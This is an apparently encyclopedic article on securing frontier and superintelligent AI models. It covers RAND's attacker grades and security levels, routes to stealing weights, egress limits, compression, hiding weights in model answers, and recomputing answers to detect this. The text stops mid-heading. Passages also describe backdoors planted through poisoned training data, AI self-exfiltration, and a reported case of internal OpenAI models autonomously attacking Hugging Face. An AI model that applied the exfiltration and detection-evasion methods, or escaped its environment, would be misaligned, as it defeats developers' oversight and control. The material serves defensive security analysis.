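# Security of superintelligent AI systems

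## What has to be protected, and why copying matters

The security of advanced AI is the branch of computer security that deals with stopping thieves from taking the most capable AI models, intruders from altering them, and people with legitimate access from using them to do harm. Most of the research concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time. A superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, would be harder to secure. Superintelligence is a much higher bar than artificial general intelligence, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as a hypothetical system that equals or beats people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

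Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has tested a defence on one. All the evidence comes from today's frontier models, the ordinary computer networks they run on, and the record of how criminals and intelligence services have broken into such networks.

### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They run a huge collection of examples through the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next output slightly better. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. A second stage, post-training,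 refines the result, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Developers also use it to train the model to refuse dangerous requests.

Inference means running the finished model. Somebody types a question, and the computer uses the weights to calculate an answer. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, suitable chips and the software to run them can do this without the developer's help or knowledge.

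The weights are stored on disc as data. Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* gives about 700 gigabytes for GPT-3, an older OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, or four bytes per parameter. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND put the frontier models of the time in the terabytes (thousands of gigabytes) and expected them to grow substantially.

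RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to guard a model's weights. During training, the weights sit in the chips' memory and in the storage where the developer saves progress. Researchers then load the trained model for experiments such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. Staff use the model inside the company. Customers reach it through a public service, usually an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests and receive answers. Sometimes a separate organisation runs the model on its own premises. The public service is difficult to secure because customers expect it to be online at all hours, so the developer cannot keep the weights it runs on disconnected from every network.

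### Theft, tampering and misuse

Computer security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which means that only authorised people can read something, from integrity, which means that nobody has altered it without permission. Theft of a model is a loss of confidentiality, though "theft" is slightly misleading because the developer still has a working copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers a typical case, in which an attacker has already broken into a server that answers customers' questions and now wants to send the weights out of the data centre, a step called exfiltration.

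Tampering is a loss of integrity. Suppose an employee slips doctored examples into the training data so that the model writes unsafe code whenever a request contains a certain phrase. Hidden behaviour activated by a trigger like this is called a backdoor. No data has been stolen, and the model behaves normally for everyone who does not know the phrase.

People can misuse a model without breaking into anything. For example, a customer with an ordinary paid account might word a request so that the model gives instructions for a weapon when it should have refused. In this case the safeguards have failed, meaning the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous tasks. Some safeguards are trained into the weights, so that the model itself tends to refuse. Others are separate systems around the model, including filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account.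 The difference between the two kinds becomes important once someone has stolen the weights.

### Why theft is the hardest to undo

A developer who discovers misuse can close the account and tighten the filter. Every customer depends on the developer's servers, so the fix reaches all of them at once. Tampering is worse because it may take a long time to find, and the developer may have to go back to an earlier clean copy or train the model again at great expense. Neither repair reverses harm already done, but in both cases the developer still controls the model. After a theft, someone else has a working copy on their own machine, and the developer has no way to reach it.

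The best evidence on whether a model can be recalled comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take such files down, which deters many casual wrongdoers. But anyone who saved a copy still has it and can post it elsewhere. The same would be true of a stolen model, except that the developer might not know who had it, or even that it had been stolen.

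Stealing a model's weights also removes most of its safeguards. Filters, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they no longer apply once a thief runs the weights elsewhere. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but a thief can fine-tune them away. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief lacks a company's reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution. Theft therefore allows every kind of misuse, with no one monitoring it.

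Copying also matters because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. According to figures RAND collected, the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and the computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At half a cent per thousand, the money spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words.

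Those prices are from 2024, and both sides of the comparison have since changed. Newer models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, which makes each answer more expensive. Developers also spend far more in total. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that covers more than training. How much a thief saves depends on what they plan to do with the stolen model. They would need their own large data centre to serve millions of customers, but not to get one set of weapon instructions.

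If a stolen model can help someone do something terrible, it can still do so after its maker has released a better one. Sella Nevo, who led the study of model weights, made this point in an interview published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Luisa Rodriguez had raised the fair objection that stolen models become outdated. Nevo rejected it for catastrophic abuse but accepted it for economic and strategic competition between countries, though a theft might still put the thief years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

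Nevo did not address another version of the objection. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight models on prominent tests. A thief today therefore gains, on average, less than a year's progress over what anyone can download for free. This limits what a theft is worth, but only while open-weight models stay close behind. If one developer reached superintelligence well before the rest, its weights would have no free substitute.

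RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. Both can be right if a leak by people who already had the files does not count as theft. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. Copying leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

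### How weights became the focus

RAND interviewed 32 people for the study, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It proposed five security levels for model weights, each meant to stop a stronger class of attacker than the level before. RAND gave two reasons for starting with weights.

There are two reasons to focus on protecting a model's weights. First, they are the product of expensive computing, data and engineering, and anyone who steals them gets the result without paying for that work. Second, weights are easier to defend than the model's architecture or training data. Many engineers need to know the architecture, the plan of how the model's units connect, and it is small enough for one of them to remember. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. The weights are in constant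 use, but hardly anyone needs to read them, so a developer can put them behind an interface that lets people use the model without giving them any means of copying it.

The size of a frontier model's weights also makes them harder to steal. Sending a terabyte over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours. A thief can copy customer records in minutes, but one stealing a frontier model has to keep up a conspicuous flow of data for much longer, and has to finish, because part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

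Companies had reached similar conclusions. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file", the model weights. He said it received more of the company's security resources than anything else.

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build, and some are short enough to explain in a conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) give the example of the transformer, the network design behind most current models, whose central idea is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. They say such insights lack the "size defense" that protects weights, and they found no strong link between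 how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard.

Stolen weights also work at once, while a stolen insight is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it. But that person can apply the insight to one generation of models after another, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. Spending patterns support this view. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments and basic research. A rival who learned the results could avoid a large part of that spending without stealing any weights.

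Weights are still a reasonable place to start, because a company that cannot protect one large, central, rarely read set of files is unlikely to do better with ideas scattered across documents, chat messages and the memories of several hundred people. But a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its lead. RAND excluded architecture, training data, source code, integrity and the misuse of legitimate access from its study, though it called them important problems.

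### Three questions about a superintelligence

Evidence from weaker systems carries over best to the question of whether people could steal a superintelligence. If it were built like current models, its weights would still be data on machines in buildings with staff, and the known ways of stealing weights would still apply. Attackers would probably be more determined because the weights would be more valuable.

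The evidence is less certain on whether people could turn a superintelligent system to harm, either by tampering with it or by misusing access they are allowed to have. Researchers have measured how often safeguards fail on today's models, but nobody knows whether a far more capable model would be harder to fool or would only do more damage when fooled.

Can it defeat security by itself? Ordinary computer security has no equivalent of this question, because a customer database does not look for a way out. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the central worry, self-exfiltration, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds it in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers: a model copies itself, or arranges to keep running, outside the environment its provider controls. Specialists already treat the problem as practical. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*,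 asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible work on AI security. Studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that hosts it came fifth for cost-effectiveness. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell AI security services, though this item is a research task as much as a product.)

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker was its own models, which it had been testing internally (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). Attacking another company's servers differs from self-exfiltration, but both involve getting past controls meant to prevent them, and these models were well short of superintelligence.

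## Who attacks, by which routes, and the five security levels

Whether a company's security is good enough depends on who is trying to get in. By the end of 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published policies that matched protections to a model's risks, but according to RAND, policies of this kind did not yet include concrete plans for security measures. RAND's study of model weights, published in May 2024, graded attackers and defences on matching scales. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied algorithmic insights in 2026, they kept the five grades of attacker and drew up five new security levels to match.

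### How the study worked

Of the 32 people RAND interviewed, 14 worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. Six were national security specialists from government, and six were prominent in the security industry. The rest were four independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier companies and two specialists in insider threats.

The researchers graded attackers by their resources. They then listed the routes by which an attacker could reach a model's weights and looked for a real case of each. They included a route if somebody had used it successfully against a real system, if several experts vouched for cases that were never made public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. Next they asked the experts how likely each grade of attacker was to succeed by each route, showed them draft scores, and held workshops where the experts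 could debate the results. Finally, they used the scores to sort defences into five levels.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND calls the grades operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. Each grade describes a single operation rather than an organisation, and includes all the capabilities of the grades below it.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited skills | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
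| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with a state's resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

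OC3 covers both insiders and outside gangs. An insider may have no hacking skills or money, but already has access that a gang would need months to gain. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap.

The same country can mount attacks at both OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and cites a *Washington Post* report that American spy agencies ran 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Even these states rarely run OC5 operations. The grade of attack a developer faces therefore depends partly on how badly a government wants the model. A government that thought a rival was close to superintelligence would have good reason to make the theft its top priority.

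The budgets exclude whatever the attacker already owns. States develop hacking tools once and use them in many operations, so their next attack may cost very little. RAND therefore considers it misleading to judge a system's security against states by the price of breaking it, as people often do when they cite figures such as $500,000 for a usable flaw in a web browser.

### Thirty-eight ways in

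RAND found 38 routes and sorted them into nine categories, four of which are ordinary hacking. The first is running unauthorised code on the victim's machines, usually by exploiting a software flaw. An old flaw is often enough to get in. The thieves who broke into LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, began by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years.

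Better-equipped attackers use zero-days, which are flaws still unknown to those who could fix them. Buyers pay between $10,000 and $2.5 million for one, and an earlier study by the same organisation found that a zero-day typically stays unknown to outsiders for five years after its discovery. States can collect them more cheaply. China requires researchers to report new flaws to the government before telling the company responsible. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a capable attacker can also break into the channels researchers use to report flaws, and so get a steady supply of other people's discoveries.

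The second category is stealing or guessing the credentials of someone who has legitimate access. In 2022 an attacker deceived Uber staff to get into the company's systems and past its second login check. The third is sabotage of the system that controls access. For decades the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened the machines it sold to other governments. The fourth is going around the main defences, for instance by finding a forgotten copy. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords and backups of employees' computers, because an access link gave wider permissions than intended. A frontier model's weights took up less space than that at the time, so large files can leak by accident too.

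Five routes apply only to AI. Some exploit the software used to build and run models, which RAND considers less secure than most other software because developers write it in a hurry and it depends on a lot of outside code. Attackers have used flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, to tamper with models and steal computing time. Other routes use a model's answers to recover the model or build an imitation of it.

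The sixth category covers unusual ways of getting at data or networks. Disconnecting a computer from the internet doesn't fully protect it. The security company ESET counted 17 families of malicious software that had reached disconnected computers on USB devices over 15 years, and suspected that states were behind all of them. One expert told RAND that tests on classified networks also found about 300 accidental connections to the outside a year. Spies can also listen to the machines themselves. The CIA once placed microphones in an office below an Egyptian embassy to pick up sounds from a cipher machine.

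The seventh category is physical entry. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank fitted devices that recorded keystrokes, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. The most extreme form is military force. On the day of Myanmar's coup in 2021, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint.

The eighth route is to attack a supplier. Hackers usually thought to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service put a backdoor into SolarWinds' software updates. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that 18,000 organisations installed the updates, and that the hackers chose more than 200 of them for closer attention, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. The hackers had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them.

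The last category is recruiting or placing people. Cuba recruited Ana Montes through her opposition to American policy in Central America, and she spied from inside American intelligence for well over a decade. Recruiters do not have to reveal who they work for. RAND points out that an employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down.

Serious attackers combine several routes. Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme, exploited at least four zero-days. According to press reports collected by RAND, the planners also attacked five suppliers and set up front companies to get one mechanic into the plant with a USB device.

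### What the scores measure

Each route has a score from 1 to 5 for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so 5 means more than 80%. RAND asked the experts to imagine one operation against an average technology company with only basic protection. Success meant getting closer to the weights, even if the attacker needed other routes to reach them. The estimate also allowed for attackers who could use a route but would decide it was too risky.

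| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff to gain access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Reaching a disconnected network | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Seizing the site by military force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

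Amateurs score 1 on 28 of the 38 routes, but they have roughly an even chance of deceiving somebody. A top-priority state operation scores 5 on 20 routes and never scores 1. Scores for bribery rise especially sharply from OC2 to OC3, which explains much of the difference between the second and third security levels.

### The five security levels

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the attacker grades, so a system at SL3 should stop most OC3 attacks. As a rule, RAND put defences against a route in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on that route. Protection against bribery therefore starts at SL3, and protection against armies at SL5. The experts then suggested changes. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

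A company reaches SL1 by using modern products sensibly. It stores the weights with an ordinary cloud provider, encrypts them where it can, installs updates within about two weeks, and asks staff for a second proof of identity when they log in. Its security team may be one person.

At SL2, the company applies the industry's best practices everywhere. The weights stay on servers, never on laptops. Staff who work with them log in with physical security keys, which are much harder to phish than codes sent by text message. The company may not call the system secure until an outside firm has tried to break in. None of these measures deals with dishonest employees, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks at this level.

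SL3 includes defences against insiders. Authorised staff can use the weights only through an interface designed to make copying hard, and at least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code. The company checks employees' backgrounds. It also hires skilled outsiders and gives them employee credentials, so that they can attack its systems as a disloyal employee could. It has to hold its suppliers to its own security standard.

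At SL4 the company relies on hardware rather than software for protection at the most important points. This includes physical limits on how fast data can leave and, where available, confidential computing, which protects the weights while chips are using them. Staff may not bring phones or laptops near the machines. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience with capable state attackers, and it can overrule product managers and company leaders. These measures make work much less convenient.

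At SL5, the weights stay either on a completely isolated network or inside special devices that can run the model but cannot release it. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. Senior staff get personal protection in case someone threatens them. If the service breaks down, engineers may not connect outside equipment to repair it, even if that prolongs the outage.

### Two, four and eight layers

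SL3 requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even after an attacker had completely broken all the others. Testers attack each layer separately, and RAND counts the failure of any layer as a failure of the whole system.

The increase is due to the number of zero-days an attacker may have. Two layers can withstand an occasional unknown flaw, but an attacker with 50 such flaws can probably get through both, and can also disable the monitoring software.

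RAND does not estimate how much each layer adds, but invented figures can show how layers combine. Suppose attackers get through any given layer half the time, and breaking one makes the others neither easier nor harder to break. The share of attacks that get through *n* layers is then 0.5ⁿ, which is 25% for two layers, about 6% for four, and about 0.4% for eight.

If there is also a 5% chance that one flaw defeats every layer at once, the chance of a successful attack on eight layers becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.004, or about 5.4%. That is nearly 14 times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared flaw. Going from four layers to eight now only halves the risk, from about 11%, instead of cutting it sixteenfold. The risk stays above 5% however many layers are added.

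Layers of security can share a flaw. Experts told RAND that even in heavily layered systems, a few people in operations or the legal department may have emergency access to all the encryption keys. An attacker who deceives or bribes one of them can bypass the layers. SL5 therefore forbids any way of recovering a lost key, even though staff who lose a key also lose the data. A chip or program shared by several layers could cause the same problem, so a security team should spend at least as much effort looking for shared components and access as adding layers.

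### Why one strong defence does not make up for a weak one

Layers of defense reduce risk because an attacker has to get through all of them, but an attacker who can choose between separate routes needs only one to work. RAND concludes that extra spending against malicious code does nothing to make up for poor protection against intruders or bribery.

If a company faces two independent attacks, one through software and one through bribery, and each has a 50% chance of obtaining the weights, an attacker who tries both has a 75% chance of success. If the company spends its whole security budget on software and cuts that risk to 1%, the attacker's chance is still 50.5%. Cutting both risks to 25% would lower it to about 44%. A real attacker would also notice which route was weaker and start there.

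A company may have some SL4 measures without having reached SL4. Excellent hardware does not protect a model if a researcher has left a copy of it on an old server. RAND generally advises companies to finish one level before investing in the next, except for measures that take years to build.

### Where the experts disagreed

The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about basic questions above that level. Some told RAND that the SL3 measures were enough to stop every kind of attacker. Others said that no system could be much of an obstacle to a state's top-priority operation. SL4 and SL5 waste a great deal of money and working time if the first group is right, and offer false comfort if the second is. The public record cannot settle the disagreement, since the best state operations are the least likely to become known. It does count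 against the view that SL3 is enough, because intelligence agencies and Microsoft have all suffered serious breaches despite investing heavily in security.

Experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris an argument for a small number. If 50 employees have full access and the chief executive is 98% sure that each would never steal the weights, the chance that all 50 are honest is about 36% (0.98^50), which leaves a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak. He doubted that any chief executive knew 50 people well enough to be even that sure of them.

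The argument assumes that any one of the 50 could take the weights alone, and good design can prevent this. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own programs on the weights with a cap on how much data comes out, up to 50 work with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Every copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. One dishonest employee would then have to recruit others or find a way around the rules. This makes the number of people with access matter less, though a larger group still gives a blackmailer more targets.

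Experts also disagreed about limits on output rate, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to normal work. In general, they agreed more easily on which measures belonged on the list than on which ones provided most of the protection, which makes it harder for a company that cannot afford all of them to choose.

RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Companies would probably need help from national security agencies, and some of the necessary equipment did not exist. RAND also wrote that nobody at the time could protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the missing measures might take about five years to develop and install. Engineers have since begun to design facilities for SL5.

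RAND defines SL5, the highest level in its framework, more cautiously than the four below it. Systems at the lower levels can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would stop *most* top-priority operations. A developer could therefore meet SL5 and still lose its model to a determined state.

### How far to trust the framework

The scores are informed opinions. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND describes the results as a rough centre of opinion rather than a true average. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but they agreed poorly about spying, physical entry, suppliers and what states can do, which are the areas that matter most for SL4 and SL5.

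Small inconsistencies in the study show how rough its method is. The number of routes open to states but out of reach for OC1 to OC3 is eight in the text, about a dozen in a summary figure, and nine based on the published scores.

Calling a score of 1 "out of reach" is also generous, because that score allows a chance of success of up to 20%. A famous AI company should expect many attempts, and if an attack works one time in ten, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success. RAND acknowledges that repeated attempts raise the odds, but the rule for assigning defences to levels uses the score for a single operation.

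RAND also did not build a system to any of the levels and have people attack it. The scores describe attacks on a poorly protected company, and the claim that the SL4 measures would stop an OC4 attacker is a further judgement. RAND says companies should not treat the levels as a formal standard. The levels are more useful for finding gaps than for certifying that a model is safe.

Some of the errors probably make the danger look smaller than it is. Researchers can list only the routes they know about, and states have kept new techniques secret for years or even decades. Most of the analysis also assumes a foreign thief. RAND warns that a company will find it much harder to protect its weights if its own government is willing to use state power against it.

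The grades classify attackers by their people, time and money, which made sense when skilled work required skilled people but is now dated. If AI agents can do that work cheaply, a small group with an OC2 budget may be able to attack as capably as an OC3 syndicate. RAND partly foresaw this and marked seven routes as liable to change very quickly: deceiving staff, cracking passwords and all five of the AI routes.

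The framework also covers only theft, not tampering or misuse. Many SL3 and SL4 measures, such as requiring two people to approve code, would make tampering harder too, but RAND did not choose or grade them for that purpose. All the attackers in the framework are human or directed by humans. A model that tried to copy itself out would start inside the defences, with its weights already loaded in the machine's memory.

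## Keeping model weights from leaving the network

An attacker who has broken into a server and found the weights still has to get them out. Unless someone can carry a disk past the guards, the weights have to travel over the network, and the developer can limit how fast data leaves it. Security staff call outgoing traffic egress, so they call this an egress limit. The quickest possible theft takes:

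time in seconds = size of the file in bits ÷ permitted rate in bits per second

A terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take about 2.2 hours to send out of the network at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. Limiting outbound traffic to the slower rate gives the security team three months to notice a theft, though it does not prevent one. If the team had a 5% chance of noticing on any given day (an invented figure), the thief would have less than a 1% chance of finishing.

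If the thief compresses the weights 16-fold, the theft takes about 5.8 days instead of 93, and the chance of finishing it unnoticed rises to 74%.

### How far a thief can compress a model

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run. A weight usually takes up 16 bits, but many services store it in 8 or 4. Compressing much further is awkward for a company, because its chips have to decompress the weights for every answer. A thief can compress them more, because they have to restore the model only once, on their own machines, and can spend days doing it. They can also retrain the restored model to repair damage from the compression.

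*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, published in January 2026, measures how far an attacker could compress a model's weights before stealing them. The researchers sorted the weights into small groups and replaced each group with the nearest match from a shared list, so the compressed file mostly recorded positions in that list. They then restored the models, retrained them briefly, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

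| Model | Bits per weight | Compression | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 | None | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 | None | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 |

The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. The researchers call this 16-fold compression, though 14-fold is closer. A leading compression method designed for everyday use left the model no better than guessing at the same size. Retraining used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data. A network of random numbers scored no better than guessing after the same retraining, so the restored model's ability came from the compressed weights.

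The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. It was retrained on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many, so the experiment cannot show whether larger models are harder to compress or this one needed more retraining. The researchers suspect larger models are easier to compress. When they compressed Llama-3-70B to 0.1 bits per weight, a 160-fold reduction, the restored weights were very close to the originals. But they did not test whether the restored model could answer questions, and small errors in the weights could spoil the answers. A multiple-choice exam may also miss damage that would show up in long, difficult tasks, and the ability to do such tasks is much of what makes a frontier model worth stealing.

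Compression also saves less when the weights are already stored at low precision. Going from 4 bits per weight to 1.15, for example, shrinks the file only about 3.5-fold. To estimate how long a limit on outgoing data would delay theft, a developer should use the size of the smallest copy that still works well, rather than the size of the file on disk.

### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A large, steady flow of unexplained data is easy to spot, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* considers a more careful thief. The developer inspects all outgoing traffic to make sure it looks like normal answers, so the thief opens many customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers that the hacked server sends them. Concealing a message inside innocent-looking data is called steganography. The time needed in days is:

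T = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the amount of data each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can hold hidden data.

The researchers modeled an attack resembling one on GPT-4. They assumed 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits, 200,000 accounts, ten pages of text per user per day (240,000 bits), and a tenth of each answer available for hiding stolen data. At that rate, stealing the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. With 32-fold compression, it takes 188 days. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of catching the thief each day, compression raises the thief's chance of success from about 0.25% to 83%.

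Some of these assumptions favour the thief. Compressing 32-fold leaves half a bit per weight, slightly less than the setting at which the small model lost eight points. The chance of detection stays the same however busy the thief is, and doesn't account for the computing needed to compress the weights on the hacked server, which the developer might notice. The thief can also read the weights unencrypted from the start, although hardware that encrypts them during use is meant to prevent this.

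The type of output affects how quickly the weights can leave the network even more than compression does. If every user also receives one image a day, outgoing traffic grows 51-fold, which is enough to carry the compressed model out in under four days. The researchers therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that produce images and speech, so that the link out of the language model's machines needs to carry only text.

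### Changing the weights to make theft harder

The researchers also tried three defences that alter the weights themselves. They first trained a model so that its weights looked more random, but this made them only 3% to 10% harder to compress. If the thief's file grew by the same percentage, a theft that takes 5.8 days would take at most 6.4 days.

They also tested an idea from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which the developer keeps changing the weights in ways that cancel out. The model gives the same answers, but pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together. They found that standard matrix calculations could largely undo the changes. They recovered a working layer easily, but had much more trouble recovering all the layers at once. The defence may therefore slow a thief down, but a developer should not rely on it.

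The researchers preferred a watermark, a faint pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it perfectly after further training on 1.2 million tokens. That is a mild test, since their own attack compressed the stolen model heavily and then retrained it on about 800 times as much text. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the mark. A watermark also does not prevent theft. The developer can read it only by obtaining the stolen weights, so it would help if a thief published the model but not if an intelligence agency kept it secret.

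### Recomputing a sample of the answers

Simple filters catch careless attempts to smuggle weights out in a model's answers. A few rules can flag long strings of numbers, and a language model can flag text that reads unnaturally, but neither works well against data hidden in small changes to sensible text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes another method. Because a developer knows exactly how its model produces an untampered answer, it can generate the answer again and compare the two.

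Researchers have modeled weight theft as a security game, a contest with fixed rules that lets them prove limits on every possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of. The thief has a program on the hacked server and an accomplice outside, who agree on a code in advance. The program receives a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and has to hide it in an answer. The thief wins if a checker lets the answer through and the accomplice can rebuild every bit from it.

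The proof depends on how many versions of an answer the checker accepts. If it accepts eight, the thief can use them to signal at most eight messages, which is three bits. In general, K acceptable versions can carry at most log₂K bits. The developer therefore wants a checker that accepts as few versions as possible without rejecting honest answers.

In principle it could accept just one. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random. The random choices come from a seed, a starting number that always generates the same series of random-looking numbers. The same model, prompt, settings and seed should therefore always give the same answer.

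Results vary slightly on real machines because they round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c may not exactly equal a + (b + c). Chips add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they are handling together. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95% of positions in the answers, only one next token appeared, and at about 5% there were two. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B on their own equipment, 99.8% of positions had only one.

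A thief who wants to avoid detection has to hide data in these near-ties. To look for this, the developer logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate, trusted server picks some answers at random and feeds each one, with its prompt, through its own copy of the model. The server uses the tokens the customer received, so one harmless difference does not affect the comparison for the rest of the answer.

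### Two ways to score a token

The server then has to check whether rounding could explain each token. Rinberg and colleagues describe two estimators, one for each common way of picking tokens at random.

In the first method, the software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number u, and picks the token whose stretch contains u. The estimator for this method, Token-IPT-DiFR, centers a narrow bell curve on u and scores the token that was sent by the share of the curve that falls on its stretch. Suppose token A covers 0 to 0.6 and token B covers 0.6 to 1. If u is 0.599 and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.01, B scores 46%, because a tiny rounding error could have changed the choice. If u is 0.2, B scores almost zero.

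Other software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Token-DiFR recreates the same noise from the seed and estimates the chance that rounding errors lifted the sent token's total above those of the other tokens. The experiments used only this estimator.

With the largest model, the first check gave about 0.1% of honest tokens the worst possible score, so the researchers added a second check on whether the token had a high probability before any randomness was applied. In the main results, a token that failed the first check but was among the model's eight most likely tokens counted as suspicious and could carry at most three bits (log₂8) of stolen data. A token that failed both checks counted as dangerous and could carry about 16 bits, because the thief could have chosen it from the entire vocabulary.

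### What the check achieved

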